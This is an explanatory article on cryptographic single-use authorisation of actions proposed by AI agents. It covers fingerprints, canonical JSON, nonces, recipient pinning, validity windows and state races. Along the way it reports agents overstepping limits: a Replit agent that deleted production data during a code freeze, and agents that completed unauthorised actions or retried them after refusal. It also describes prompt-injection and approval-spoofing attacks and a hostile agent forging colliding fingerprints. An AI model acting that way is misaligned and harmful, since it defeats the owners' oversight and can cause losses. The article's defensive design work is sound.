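# Single-use authorisation of actions requested by AI agents: nonces, fingerprints, recipient pinning and validity windows

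## What a single-use authorisation is and what it must withstand

A single-use authorisation is a permission that a program can check, covering one exact action for one recipient, once, within a short period. Interest in it has grown with AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to send email, move money, delete files or deploy code. Many agent products pause before such an action and ask somebody for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. Often the answer is little more than the word "yes", and the engineering problem is to turn it into something a program can compare with the action about to happen.

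For example, an agent that handles a company's bills asks at 10:00:00 to pay 500.00 USD from account A-12 to supplier S-88 for invoice 1047. Someone in accounts approves the request at 10:02:00.

### The parties and the path of a call

This payment involves four parties. The agent proposes it. The approver, either a person or an automated system standing in for one, decides whether it may go ahead. The gateway, a component outside the agent's reach, checks the resulting permission and then performs or releases the action. The receiving service, here the bank's payment interface, moves the money.

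Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. This separation makes authorisation harder because an intermediary can exercise authority that the original requester never had, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

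The model reads descriptions of the available tools and outputs a structured call that names a payment tool and gives the two accounts, the amount and the invoice number as arguments. A host program normally executes the call and returns the result to the model, which never contacts the bank directly.

A gateway interrupts that path. In the reference design built by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway receives the call and rewrites it as an action descriptor, a structured record of everything that matters about the proposed action. It then checks a policy to determine whether to allow the action, refuse it or require approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an opaque reference number. The approver reviews the request on a separate device and decides. That decision is the approval, and it produces the authorisation, a permission that can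 be checked. When the agent returns with its reference number, the gateway marks the authorisation as used and executes the stored descriptor. If the agent sends different details the second time, nothing runs. In another mode, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token and the receiving service does the final checking itself.

All of this depends on where the trust boundary is. Kodathala and colleagues trust the approver's device and the gateway's host, including its policy, credentials and records. They don't trust anything the agent can read or write: its memory, its tools, the machine it runs on, any password on that machine, and the chat window in which it talks to its owner. They assume that the agent chooses every argument and every word of explanation with hostile intent.

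There is evidence that the boundary is worthwhile. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a live test with a 5,000-dollar bounty in which people tried to talk a model into actions it should not take. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, which software enforced before each tool call, a comparable group made 879 attempts and none succeeded. The test compared two policies and did not directly assess single use, but it does show that a rule enforced in code can work where the model's own judgement fails.

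UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased live records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies during a code freeze. The user had repeated the instruction to freeze, but it existed only in the conversation. The agent's credentials still gave it access to the production database, and no human saw the exact change before it ran.

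### Why a plain yes is too little

Uchibeke writes that today's agents have "passwords but no permission slips". This distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that particular request may go ahead. An agent can prove its identity and still not be authorised to pay S-88.

Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails both conditions, because anyone who can write in that channel can supply it and it specifies no amount or payee. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had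 requested the reset, who was not the owner.

A session flag stores an approval in a database field, such as approved = true. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software libraries on which developers build agents, and found that they keep approvals as unsigned flags or true/false values in the run's state. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, four allowed some party to change the action between approval and execution. These results describe each library's documented approval feature, and a careful team can build something better on top. The default still matters because developers who add an approval step tend to assume that it approves a specific action.

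A one-time code on the approver's phone moves the decision away from the agent but carries no more information about the payment than the flag does. Earlier European banking rules for strong customer authentication address this problem by requiring that the code a payer enters depend on the amount and the payee, that the payer see both, and that a change to either invalidate the code.

Much of the web relies on bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving knowledge of a secret key. Its sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. If such a token covered payments from A-12, the agent or anyone who had copied the token could make the 500.00 USD payment to S-88 and any other payment from that account within the hour.

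Newer designs tie a token to its holder. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes proof-of-possession tokens, which require a fresh signature for each use, made with a key that only the legitimate agent holds. A stolen token is therefore useless without the key. The signature requirement does not help when the agent itself is faulty or compromised, because the agent has the key and can sign a request for the wrong payment.

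An approval can reach the gateway intact and still be too vague to enforce. "Pay the outstanding supplier invoices" is a goal that dozens of different payments would satisfy. UT Austin states the rule as binding an approval to one exact effect and one exact state, never to a goal.

### Four misuses

*Replay* means using an authorisation again after the action it permits has been carried out. For example, the gateway pays S-88 at 10:02:05. The same authorisation arrives again at 10:02:40 and the gateway pays a second time, so S-88 receives a total of 1,000.00 USD for one invoice.

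*Substitution* is using an authorisation for an action other than the one the approver accepted. For example, the approver approves 500.00 USD, but the call that runs is for 5,000.00 USD.

An authorisation can also reach the wrong party. A second agent with no permission to touch A-12 might find the authorisation in a shared log and present it as its own. Similarly, a token meant for one service can be presented to another that wrongly accepts it, a threat Jones and Hardt list as token redirect.

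In *late use*, the agent presents the authorisation for the first time the following Monday, after somebody in accounts has paid invoice 1047 by hand. This requires no alteration and no second copy. UT Austin lists the belief that an approval stays valid until somebody uses it as a common misunderstanding.

A defence against one of these may not stop another. The second payment in the replay matches the approved details exactly, so comparing details will let it through. Monday's payment is the first use of its authorisation, so checking a list of used authorisations won't stop it.

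Some of this comes from thieves who copy tokens out of logs, browser histories or unprotected connections. Some comes from injected instructions, which are text in an email, a web page or the invoice itself that the model follows as though its owner had written it. The agent then presents an authorisation it legitimately holds, for a payment that someone else has chosen.

Many repeated actions involve no attacker. A bank may make a payment, for instance, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back, and the agent, seeing no result, reasonably tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. It tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement,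 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. Every run included an uncertain outcome by design, so these rates would badly overstate how often agents repeat ordinary payments. They are still high enough that anyone running agents at volume should routinely expect duplicates. Some of those duplicates will arrive under a newly issued token, which Xu and colleagues call semantic replay.

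An honest agent can also cause the other three misuses. It may notice a late fee and change the amount to 520.00 USD after the approver has seen 500.00. It may pass the job and its authorisation to a helper agent. Or its machine may crash at 10:01 and restart two days later with the request still queued. In each case, the gateway can check whether the request matches the approval, but it cannot determine the motive.

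### Hashes, codes, signatures and nonces

Four standard tools do most of the work of checking that fit.

A cryptographic hash function turns any string of bytes into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Equal inputs give equal outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. The hash of the payment details can therefore serve as their fingerprint. If someone changes the amount from 500.00 to 5,000.00, the details no longer match the original hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can alter the details can also compute a new hash for them.

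A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. The gateway computes a short tag from the message and the key, and nobody without the key can produce or check the tag. This is enough when a gateway is checking permissions it issued itself. It is weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone who can check a tag could also have made it.

To make a digital signature, the approver's device signs the details with a private key. The bank, or an auditor a year later, can use the matching public key to verify that the device signed these exact details, but cannot use it to forge another signature.

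A nonce is a value used once, usually a long random number. It distinguishes authorisations that would otherwise have the same contents, such as those for two separate payments of 500.00 USD to S-88. To prevent reuse, the gateway must record the nonces it has accepted and reject repeats, because an exact copy of a signed message still carries a valid signature.

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) introduced nonces to authentication protocols. It assumed an intruder who could alter, copy and replay any message on the network. It used timestamps only for mail, not for live conversations, because they require a reliable source of time across the whole network. Timestamps gained a larger role with *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981), which showed that they prevent the replay of compromised keys. *Authentication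 Revisited* (Schroeder, Gifford and Needham) later restated the criticism of the 1978 protocol, that an enemy with one old key and a copied message could impersonate the originator of a conversation indefinitely, and discussed a solution.

### Four questions, four bindings

The approver's yes at 10:02:00 leaves four things open, and each has a binding that settles it.

| Question | Binding | In the example | Misuse it addresses |
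|---|---|---|---|
| Which action? | Fingerprint of the action descriptor | 500.00 USD from A-12 to S-88 for invoice 1047 | Substitution |
| For whom? | Recipient pinning: the only payee, service or executor for which the authorisation is valid | S-88 as payee, the company's bank as service, the requesting agent as presenter | Transfer to another party |
| Until when? | Validity window: the earliest and latest moments of acceptance | A short period after the approval at 10:02:00 | Late use |
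| How many times? | Nonce, with a consumption record of the authorisations already used | Once | Replay |

Needham and Schroeder already argued for two of these separately. They observed that an intruder could redirect the conversation to someone else if the server's reply omitted the intended recipient's name, and could pass off an old reply as a new one if it omitted the nonce.

Current designs divide the fields differently. The sample code in UT Austin's slides checks the expiry time, fingerprint and nonce, and includes the recipients in the fingerprinted details. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a scheme for agent permissions, a gateway compares the requested action and resource with the token. It also checks the identity of the agent presenting the token, the expiry time, the number of uses left and whether anyone has revoked the token. The separate identity check is useful because a fingerprint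 of the payment fixes the payee but does not stop a different agent from presenting the authorisation, unless the descriptor also names the agent. None of these checks establishes whether invoice 1047 is genuine, so if the approver has accepted a forged one, it will still be paid as approved.

The action, the recipient and the closing time stay fixed once the approver has decided, so they can go in a signed authorisation that anyone with the public key can check. The number of uses left, in the last row of the table, changes with the first payment, and inspecting one copy of the authorisation cannot reveal whether another has already been used. *AGENTCAP* therefore puts the fixed claims in the signed token and keeps the current count at the gateway.

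## Describing the action exactly and computing its fingerprint

An agent can request the same payment to S-88 with the amount written as 500 or "500.00", with the supplier's trading name, or with the fields in a different order. SHA-256 produces an unrelated hash for each version, so a gateway that hashed the raw call would refuse the approved payment whenever the agent rephrased it. The gateway must therefore convert each call to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing an action as bytes, before hashing it. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, authorises actions from their canonical forms, so that identical actions under the same state and policy always get the same decision.

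For a tool call *q*, Kodathala and colleagues write the whole operation in two lines:

```
Δ = Canon(q)
h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))
```

Here Δ is the action descriptor, JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (a published set of rules for writing structured data as bytes), and *h* is the fingerprint. Software libraries provide JCS and SHA-256, but developers have to write Canon themselves for each tool, and this requires most of the judgement.

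### From the call to a descriptor

Describing an action exactly starts with a closed, typed schema for each tool, which lists every argument the tool accepts and its type. "Closed" means that the gateway refuses any call with an argument not on the list. Kodathala and colleagues also allow at most one amount and one currency per call, so the gateway and the bank can't read different totals from it. If a tool has no schema, their gateway always asks the approver and flags the missing schema.

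*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if changing its value can change the principal, the recipient, the resource or the execution authority of the call. For an email tool, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are content. The paper tested whether software could infer these roles from names and context. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. That is far too many for a security check, so someone who knows the tool has to declare them.

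Xu and colleagues found much the same for whole tools. They took 74 tool schemas from AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents, and disguised the 27 high-risk ones. Methods that judged a tool by its name or description accepted all 27. A method that relied on authenticated declarations rejected all 27 and accepted the 47 harmless tools. But authentication only proves that nobody has altered a declaration. When they deliberately marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases ended in unsafe execution.

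The gateway next replaces names with identifiers. If the agent gives the payee as "Harlow Paper", the gateway looks this up in the supplier register, which the agent must not be able to edit, and writes S-88. If two suppliers match, it should refuse the call. Xu and colleagues apply this rule to every ambiguous call because they consider an uncertain identity worse than none. The gateway should also write out any default the agent left unstated, such as the currency. Otherwise a software update that changes the default would change the payment without changing its description.

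Then the gateway normalises the values. Kodathala and colleagues make file paths absolute and, when the gateway's own host carries out the action, resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. They reduce a web address to its scheme, host, port and path, and reject it if it contains user information. They put email addresses in lower case, convert international domain names to their standard encoding, and store a shell command as a list of separate arguments. Each rule assumes that two spellings have the same effect, and somebody has to check that for each service. Lower-casing an email address is safe with nearly every provider, although the mail standards allow the part before the @ to be case-sensitive. Dropping everything after the question mark in a web address would be a mistake if the service takes its instructions from there.

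For money, the simplest rule is a decimal string with a fixed number of places, so 500, 500.0 and 500.00 all become "500.00".

It is less obvious what else belongs in the descriptor. Kodathala and colleagues include the class of effect (such as pay, send or delete), every target, the user, the session, the agent, the claimed origin of the request, and its issue and expiry times. They leave out the agent's free-text explanation. Because the times are included, two requests for the same payment made a minute apart have different fingerprints. This is fine for tying an approval to one request, but it means the fingerprint can't be used to recognise the second request as a repeat.

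Xu and colleagues therefore separate an action's identity from its execution context. The identity covers the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target resource. The executor, session, task and versions of the policy and schema go into the context, which restricts where and by whom the authorisation can be used but doesn't make the payment a new one. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) instead includes a nonce, so two attempts at the same action always give different values. A gateway can reasonably keep one value of each kind. The descriptor below contains only the payment.

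### Writing the descriptor as bytes

JSON, the usual text format for tool calls, allows the same data to be written in many ways. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) removes that variation. A conforming program emits no whitespace between elements, sorts the field names, writes numbers and strings as JavaScript does, and encodes the result in UTF-8. It keeps the order of lists, so a list of email recipients may need sorting in the schema step, while the arguments of a shell command must stay in their original order. The input may not contain two fields with the same name, because programs differ in which of the two values they use.

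The payment then has exactly one form:

```
{"action":"pay","amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","from":"A-12","invoice":"1047","to":"S-88"}
```

| Change | Effect on the fingerprint | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Different field order, extra spaces | None | JCS sorts the names and removes the spaces |
| 500 instead of "500.00" | None | The gateway has already normalised the amount |
| "Harlow Paper" instead of S-88 | None | The gateway has already looked up the name |
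| A reworded explanation from the agent | None | The explanation is outside the descriptor |
| 520.00 or 5,000.00 | Changes | Different amount |
| EUR, S-89 or invoice 1048 | Changes | Different currency, payee or invoice |
| An added "memo" argument | The gateway refuses the call | The schema is closed |
| New bank details for S-88 in the register | None | The descriptor contains only the supplier number |

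JCS does not handle the second and third rows. It correctly treats "500" and "500.00" as different strings, because it has no information that they are amounts. It also doesn't reconcile different Unicode encodings of the same accented letter. The last row is more worrying, because a fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details can redirect a payment without changing its fingerprint. Either the descriptor must include the account number itself, or the gateway must check the supplier's record separately.

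Amounts and identifiers should be strings because JSON numbers can lose information. JCS treats every number as a double-precision value, which can't represent every integer above 9007199254740992. Account number 9007199254740993 would round to 9007199254740992, so two different accounts would share a fingerprint even if the hash function were secure. Rundgren and colleagues require strings for numbers that don't fit this format, and say that monetary data would presumably not use floating point.

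Strings can also change the hash, because some programs convert a string such as "055" into a number when they read it and later write back "55". Leaving the string unchanged until after hashing prevents this. *Action Reference* (2026), a draft format for identifying agent actions, uses only string fields. It notes that the ordinary JSON functions in Python and Node.js match JCS within a "safe band" of inputs that includes plain ASCII values and properly formatted timestamps. A French supplier's name with an accented letter falls outside that band.

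#### Why not simply join the fields?

Skipping these steps and hashing the values end to end can give two different payments the same fingerprint. In the running example, joining the account and the amount gives `A-12500.00` both for a payment of 500.00 from account A-12 and for a payment of 2500.00 from account A-1. A longer hash would not help, because its input would be identical for both payments.

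A separator such as a comma fixes this only if no value can contain a comma. Putting each value's length in front of it works, as does JSON, which encloses each string in quotation marks, escapes any quotation mark inside it and names every value. The names also prevent two values from being swapped unnoticed. Toraman's digest has ten named string fields, and one of its published test cases swaps the action's identifier with its canonical name to check that the digests differ. Kodathala and colleagues encode the challenge that the approver's device signs as a JSON object for the same reason.

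#### When two languages write a number differently

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes an approval protocol that binds a decision to a digest of the whole action. Kodathala and colleagues rated it the strongest outside design they tested, and it blocked their attempts to substitute another action after approval. The digest's one documented weakness is that the toolkit writes floating-point numbers in Python's style (500.0, for example, where JavaScript writes 500) instead of following RFC 8785. As a result, three of five sample values would hash differently in a verifier written in another language.

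This fails closed, because the verifier computes a different digest for the approved action, finds no match and refuses it. The mismatch doesn't give two different actions the same digest, so an attacker can't use it to substitute another action. But an honest user's valid approval doesn't work, and security may suffer later if an annoyed operator turns the check off. Developers in each language can catch the problem before release with test vectors, which are published inputs with their expected hashes.

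The mismatch would be more serious if a gateway used the same digest to search the consumption record for duplicates. A payment already made under one spelling would look new under the other, and the gateway could let it through again. A missed match is safe when the gateway is comparing a call with its approval, because the gateway then refuses the call.

### Purpose tag, hash and length

Suppose the company signs both payment authorisations and log entries that record payment requests. If both contain the same fields, their canonical bytes may be identical, in which case a signature on a log entry would pass as an authorisation. A purpose tag prevents this by adding a fixed label, different for each use, to the data before hashing.

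Toraman hashes the canonical JSON to get 32 bytes, puts a 26-byte tag in front and hashes the resulting 58 bytes again. *APS* (2026), a draft format for agent "passports", puts a tag and a zero byte directly before the canonical JSON, with one tag for the passport's identifier and another for its signature. The zero byte marks where the tag ends, since canonical JSON never contains a raw zero byte. Using that layout, the running payment's fingerprint would be:

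```
SHA-256( "supplier-payment-v1" || 0x00 || canonical bytes )
```

where `||` means joining. Joining is safe here because the boundary is unambiguous.

A fingerprint doesn't keep the payment confidential. Anyone who finds it in a shared log and knows the other fields can hash every amount up to 10,000.00 USD until one matches. An ordinary laptop can try all million candidates in seconds. Toraman therefore requires a nonce with at least 128 bits of randomness, and notes that nobody can verify the randomness from the digest. A gateway that needs a stable value for detecting repeats can use a MAC instead.

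A full fingerprint is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Developers often shorten it for log lines and screens, but this makes matches much easier to find. With an *n*-bit fingerprint, finding an input that matches a given fingerprint takes about 2^n tries. Finding any two inputs that match each other takes only about 2^(n/2), for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. After *k* tries, the chance of such a collision is roughly 1 − e^(−k²/2^(n+1)).

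| Length kept | Tries to find any two that match | Tries to match one given value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2^16, about 65,000 | 2^32, about 4.3 billion |
| 64 bits | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 2^64 |
| 128 bits | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| 256 bits | 2^128 | 2^256 |

With a 32-bit fingerprint, hashing 2^16 different inputs gives a 39% chance of a collision, and hashing about 77,000 gives an even chance. A machine computing ten million hashes a second can hash 77,000 inputs in under a hundredth of a second. It needs about seven minutes to find an input that matches a given fingerprint.

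Designers should plan for the smaller figure, because a hostile agent can compose both actions itself, one harmless and one harmful, and seek approval for the harmless one. To make their fingerprints match, it needs some freedom to vary the actions. A free-text field allows plenty of variation, and the payment schema above allows much less, but nobody should rely on that restriction. A shortened fingerprint is fine as a label for people, provided the gateway compares all 256 bits.

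### Testing whether equal actions match

Whether Canon works is an empirical matter. It can fail by giving equivalent calls different fingerprints or different actions the same fingerprint.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLease, a system that records how often an authorisation has been used, on 324 pairs of calls with equivalent effects and 324 pairs with different effects. The pairs covered 27 high-risk tools and were held back from development. Canonicalisation rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to 3. None of the pairs with different effects collided.

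This is good evidence that tool-specific rules are worth writing. As Xu and colleagues put it, "deterministic serialization alone is not semantic canonicalization". A perfect JCS library would still treat a supplier's name and its number as two payees. The absence of collisions in 324 tries is weaker evidence than it may look, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% at 95% confidence. The pairs were also a fixed set, whereas an attacker would look for a pair that the developers hadn't thought of.

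### The state of the thing acted on

Everything so far concerns the request. The object of the request can change while the request stays the same.

Suppose an agent asks to delete the folder `/shared/archive/2019`, which holds three old files. The approver checks the list of files and agrees at 14:00. At 14:04 a colleague saves her audit notes in the folder. At 14:06 the agent presents its authorisation, the path and operation match, and the gateway deletes four files, including her notes. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a fact changes after someone checks it but before anyone acts on it.

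In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) made the first study of such races in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo's 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and kept the 66 ordinary user tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labelled these by hand and found that 56 of the 66 have an early call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed.

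They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, identified in advance from their descriptions. It caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging environment.

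With all three defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks, and the gap between check and use shrank by 95%. Only the fusing had much effect, but it suits approvals least, because a person has to make a decision after the check and before the use. In the folder example the gap is six minutes, some 200 times longer than the one Lilienthal and Hong measured. No fused tool can remove it, so the gateway has to check the folder again.

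*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) later studied races within a single step of a browser agent, where the page changes after the agent has picked a target and before its click arrives. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, counted only two papers on these races among the 39 he surveyed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three deployed agent products, where an approval failed to cover what ran. In 12 of them, the product executed something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something had changed, such as a script's contents or the place a link pointed to. Both failures therefore occur in released products, though these counts don't measure how often.

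#### Recording the state

To fix this, the gateway also records a fingerprint of the resource in the authorisation, beside the fingerprint of the action. The resource fingerprint can take several forms.

The gateway can hash a file's contents directly. To fingerprint the folder, it can list every file beneath it with its hash, sort the list, serialise it and hash the result. The colleague's new file changes that value, as would an edit to one of the original three.

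Many systems already keep a version number that rises with each change, and comparing it takes much less computation than hashing a large folder. Web services offer a version label called an ETag. A client sends the label back in an If-Match header, and the server carries out the request only if the label is still current. In Git, the system programmers use to track code, a commit identifier is a hash of the contents and their history, while a branch name points to whatever commit is newest. In one of Santos-Grueiro's advisories, a plugin was approved at one pinned commit, but the product ran the latest commit of a branch.

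The gateway should read the version itself. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared a check that used the version recorded by the runtime with one that used the version written by the model in its proposal. Across 3,456 proposals from three small open models, the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's version and in none when it used the runtime's. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models wrote a different version from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record.

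The gateway also cannot leave the rechecking to the agent. Santos-Grueiro ran five models through service tasks in which the facts behind an approval changed midway. The prompt allowed the agents to make a change only while those facts still held. In 14 cases, the agents could have discovered the new facts with their own tools. Without a notice, four of the models still completed the unauthorised action in 8 to 13 of these cases, and the fifth did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

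#### Comparing it at the last moment

If a system reads the version, finds that it matches and then sends an unconditional delete, the resource can change in the short gap between the check and the delete. Zheng and colleagues forced a change into that gap on a PostgreSQL database and got unsafe writes 45.5% of the time, the same rate as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the same check let through unsafe writes at most 0.2% of the time. Accidental changes therefore rarely fall in the gap, but anybody who can time a change can exploit it. The check and the action should be a single operation, as they are with If-Match or a database update that names the expected version.

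Ordinary file systems have no conditional delete for a whole folder. A gateway can approximate one by checking the contents of the files on the approved list and deleting only those files. It then removes the folder with a command that fails unless the folder is empty, so the audit notes would not be deleted.

An approval can match the current version of a record and still have been revoked. In Santos-Grueiro's example, one approval applies to version 7 of a support ticket and is still live. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody grants a second approval for that version and then revokes it. A gateway that checks separately for a live approval and a current version could use the first approval to pass one check and the second to pass the other, and accept a change that nobody currently authorises. The state fingerprint therefore belongs in the same authorisation as the action, where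 neither can be swapped for another.

### Too strict or too loose

If the fingerprint covers every field, the system will refuse many harmless requests. Suppose the payment schema has a memo field, and the agent writes "Inv. 1047" where the approver saw "Invoice 1047". The fingerprints differ, so the system refuses the payment. Leaving the memo out of the descriptor fixes that, but it also lets the agent put anything in the memo after approval, including confidential information that would then go to the supplier.

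A substitution is the more serious error because it can go unnoticed until somebody reads the bank statement, whereas an unnecessary refusal is visible and usually requires only another approval. For payments and deletions, it therefore seems right to begin with strict matching. Strict matching is also less of a burden than it looks if the gateway executes its stored descriptor, because the agent then returns with a reference number and doesn't have to repeat the memo word for word.

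An approver can explicitly authorise expected variation. Kodathala and colleagues let a user approve similar future actions under a grant that fixes every argument except those it allows to vary within a limit. An amount can vary up to a cap and free text up to a set length, but recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses can never vary. With a cap of 525.00 USD, the grant would allow the 520.00 payment with its late fee but not a payment to S-89.

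Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off for the state of a resource. They took 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a stored file or granting a role, and changed the data just before each write, sometimes harmfully and sometimes not. A check that refused after any change anywhere in the system blocked all 1,600 harmless cases. A check on the version of the one record blocked 80% of them. A third check, which tested only the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether anything still referred to the file, blocked none. All three prevented every write that was unsafe under the conditions the researchers had declared. The mix of cases was artificial, so the 80% isn't a forecast, but a version check will clearly refuse a good deal of legitimate work on a busy system.

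The condition check works only if somebody has thought of the right conditions. When the researchers added five hazards outside the declared list, it let all five through. The version check caught three. It missed the other two because the change was in a different table, so the record's own version stayed the same. In one of these, as with the folder, a job started to depend on a file after the agent had read that nothing used it. Adding a search for such references to the delete command stopped the deletion if the reference was already in place, but not if adding the reference and deleting the file overlapped. The researchers prevented this by making both operations take the same lock first, which raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

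For the shared folder, a sensible compromise would be a strict list of files with a few declared exceptions, such as the thumbnail files that some operating systems create when a person opens a folder. If anything else has changed, the gateway should refuse and give the reason. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and the value observed.

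## Pinning the recipient and the party allowed to use the authorisation

The descriptor of the running payment includes S-88, so its fingerprint already fixes who gets the money. The authorisation also needs to name the service that may accept it, the agent that may present it and the job it belongs to, because the fingerprint doesn't fix these. Each omission causes a different problem.

### Payee, service, agent and task

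*The final recipient* is the payee of a payment or the addressee of a message. If the authorisation covered only "500.00 USD from A-12 for invoice 1047", an agent that followed instructions hidden in the invoice could send the money to S-89. The payment would still match the authorisation, so the gateway would allow it. For an email, the authorisation has to fix every address, including those in blind copy.

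*The accepting service* matters when more than one service could act on the same authorisation. Say the company can pay from A-12 through the bank's own interface or through a payment processor, and both can verify the approver's signature. If the authorisation names neither, the agent can present it to both. Each checks only its own consumption record, finds no earlier use and pays, so S-88 receives 1,000.00 USD in total. A single-use rule therefore works only if the authorisation names one service or all the services share one record.

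Pinning *the presenting agent* matters if a second agent finds the authorisation in a shared log. With the payee and amount fixed, the damage is modest. S-88 gets 500.00 USD, perhaps before somebody has finished querying the invoice, the first agent's own request fails, and the payment is logged under the wrong agent. The damage is much worse when the action returns data, because whoever presents an authorisation to export the statements for A-12 receives those statements.

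Pinning an authorisation to *the session or task* separates different jobs done by the same agent. Suppose the agent that pays bills also answers suppliers' emails. Accounts cancels the bill run because invoice 1047 is in dispute, but the authorisation is still in the agent's memory when an email arrives asking for prompt payment. The agent, bank, payee and amount are all correct, but the gateway blocks the payment because the authorisation's task identifier doesn't match any open task.

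Developers can't take that identifier from the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, because its 28 July revision removed protocol-level sessions and the header that identified them. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. A hostile agent could insert a handle from another job, since it writes its own tool arguments. The gateway should therefore create the task identifier itself and record which agent it belongs to.

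### Identifiers instead of names

The gateway already identifies the payee by supplier or account number when it builds the descriptor. The other pins need stable identifiers too, because display names are easy to share, change or imitate. Any agent can call itself "accounts-agent". MCP recommends that clients identify themselves on every request, which is useful for logs, but a client can give any name.

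Usually, the service's identifier is a web address, the agent's is a hash of its public key, and the task's is a random value from the gateway.

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) gives two useful rules for service addresses. If one host serves many customers, the identifier should include the customer's part of the address, because otherwise one customer could use a token on another's data. The identifier should also be a real network address where possible, so that the client can check that it is talking to whoever controls it. With an abstract label such as "payments-prod", somebody has to verify the match by other means.

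### Lowe's attack and the confused deputy

The classic case of a missing name is the public-key protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Once two parties, A and B, have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages to prove their identities to each other. {X}K_B means X encrypted with B's public key, so that only B can read it. N_A and N_B are nonces chosen by A and B.

```
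1.  A → B:  {N_A, A}K_B
2.  B → A:  {N_A, N_B}K_A
3.  A → B:  {N_B}K_B
```

When message 3 arrives, B concludes that A sent it, because only A could have read N_B in message 2.

Lowe (1995) found the flaw 17 years later. The attack starts when A opens an ordinary conversation with a dishonest party, I. I decrypts A's first message and re-encrypts it for B, posing as A. B replies with {N_A, N_B}K_A. I can't read this reply but can forward it to A, who finds her own nonce in it and takes it for I's answer. She sends N_B back, encrypted for I. Now I knows N_B and can send it to B, who wrongly believes he is talking to A.

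The attack works because message 2 is valid in two different conversations, even though the encryption is unbroken and both nonces are fresh. Lowe's repair adds the responder's identity, making the message {N_A, N_B, B}K_A. A expects I's name, finds B's and stops. Lowe (1996) used FDR, a program that checks models of protocols, to discover the attack. He also used it to show that the repaired protocol is secure in a small system, then proved that this result extends to systems of any size.

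Current web standards include much the same fix. An agent's client may deal with several authorisation servers, which issue tokens. A malicious server may get the client to send it a code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls this a mix-up attack. To prevent it, each response names its issuer, and the client compares that name with the one it recorded at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires this comparison when the name is present, and the two strings must match exactly, including any trailing slash. Servers *should* include the name but are not currently required to, although a later revision will probably require it.

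In Lowe's attack, A unknowingly uses her private key for I's benefit, which makes her a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output in the billing file there. The compiler overwrote the company's billing records because nothing connected its authority to the user's choice of target.

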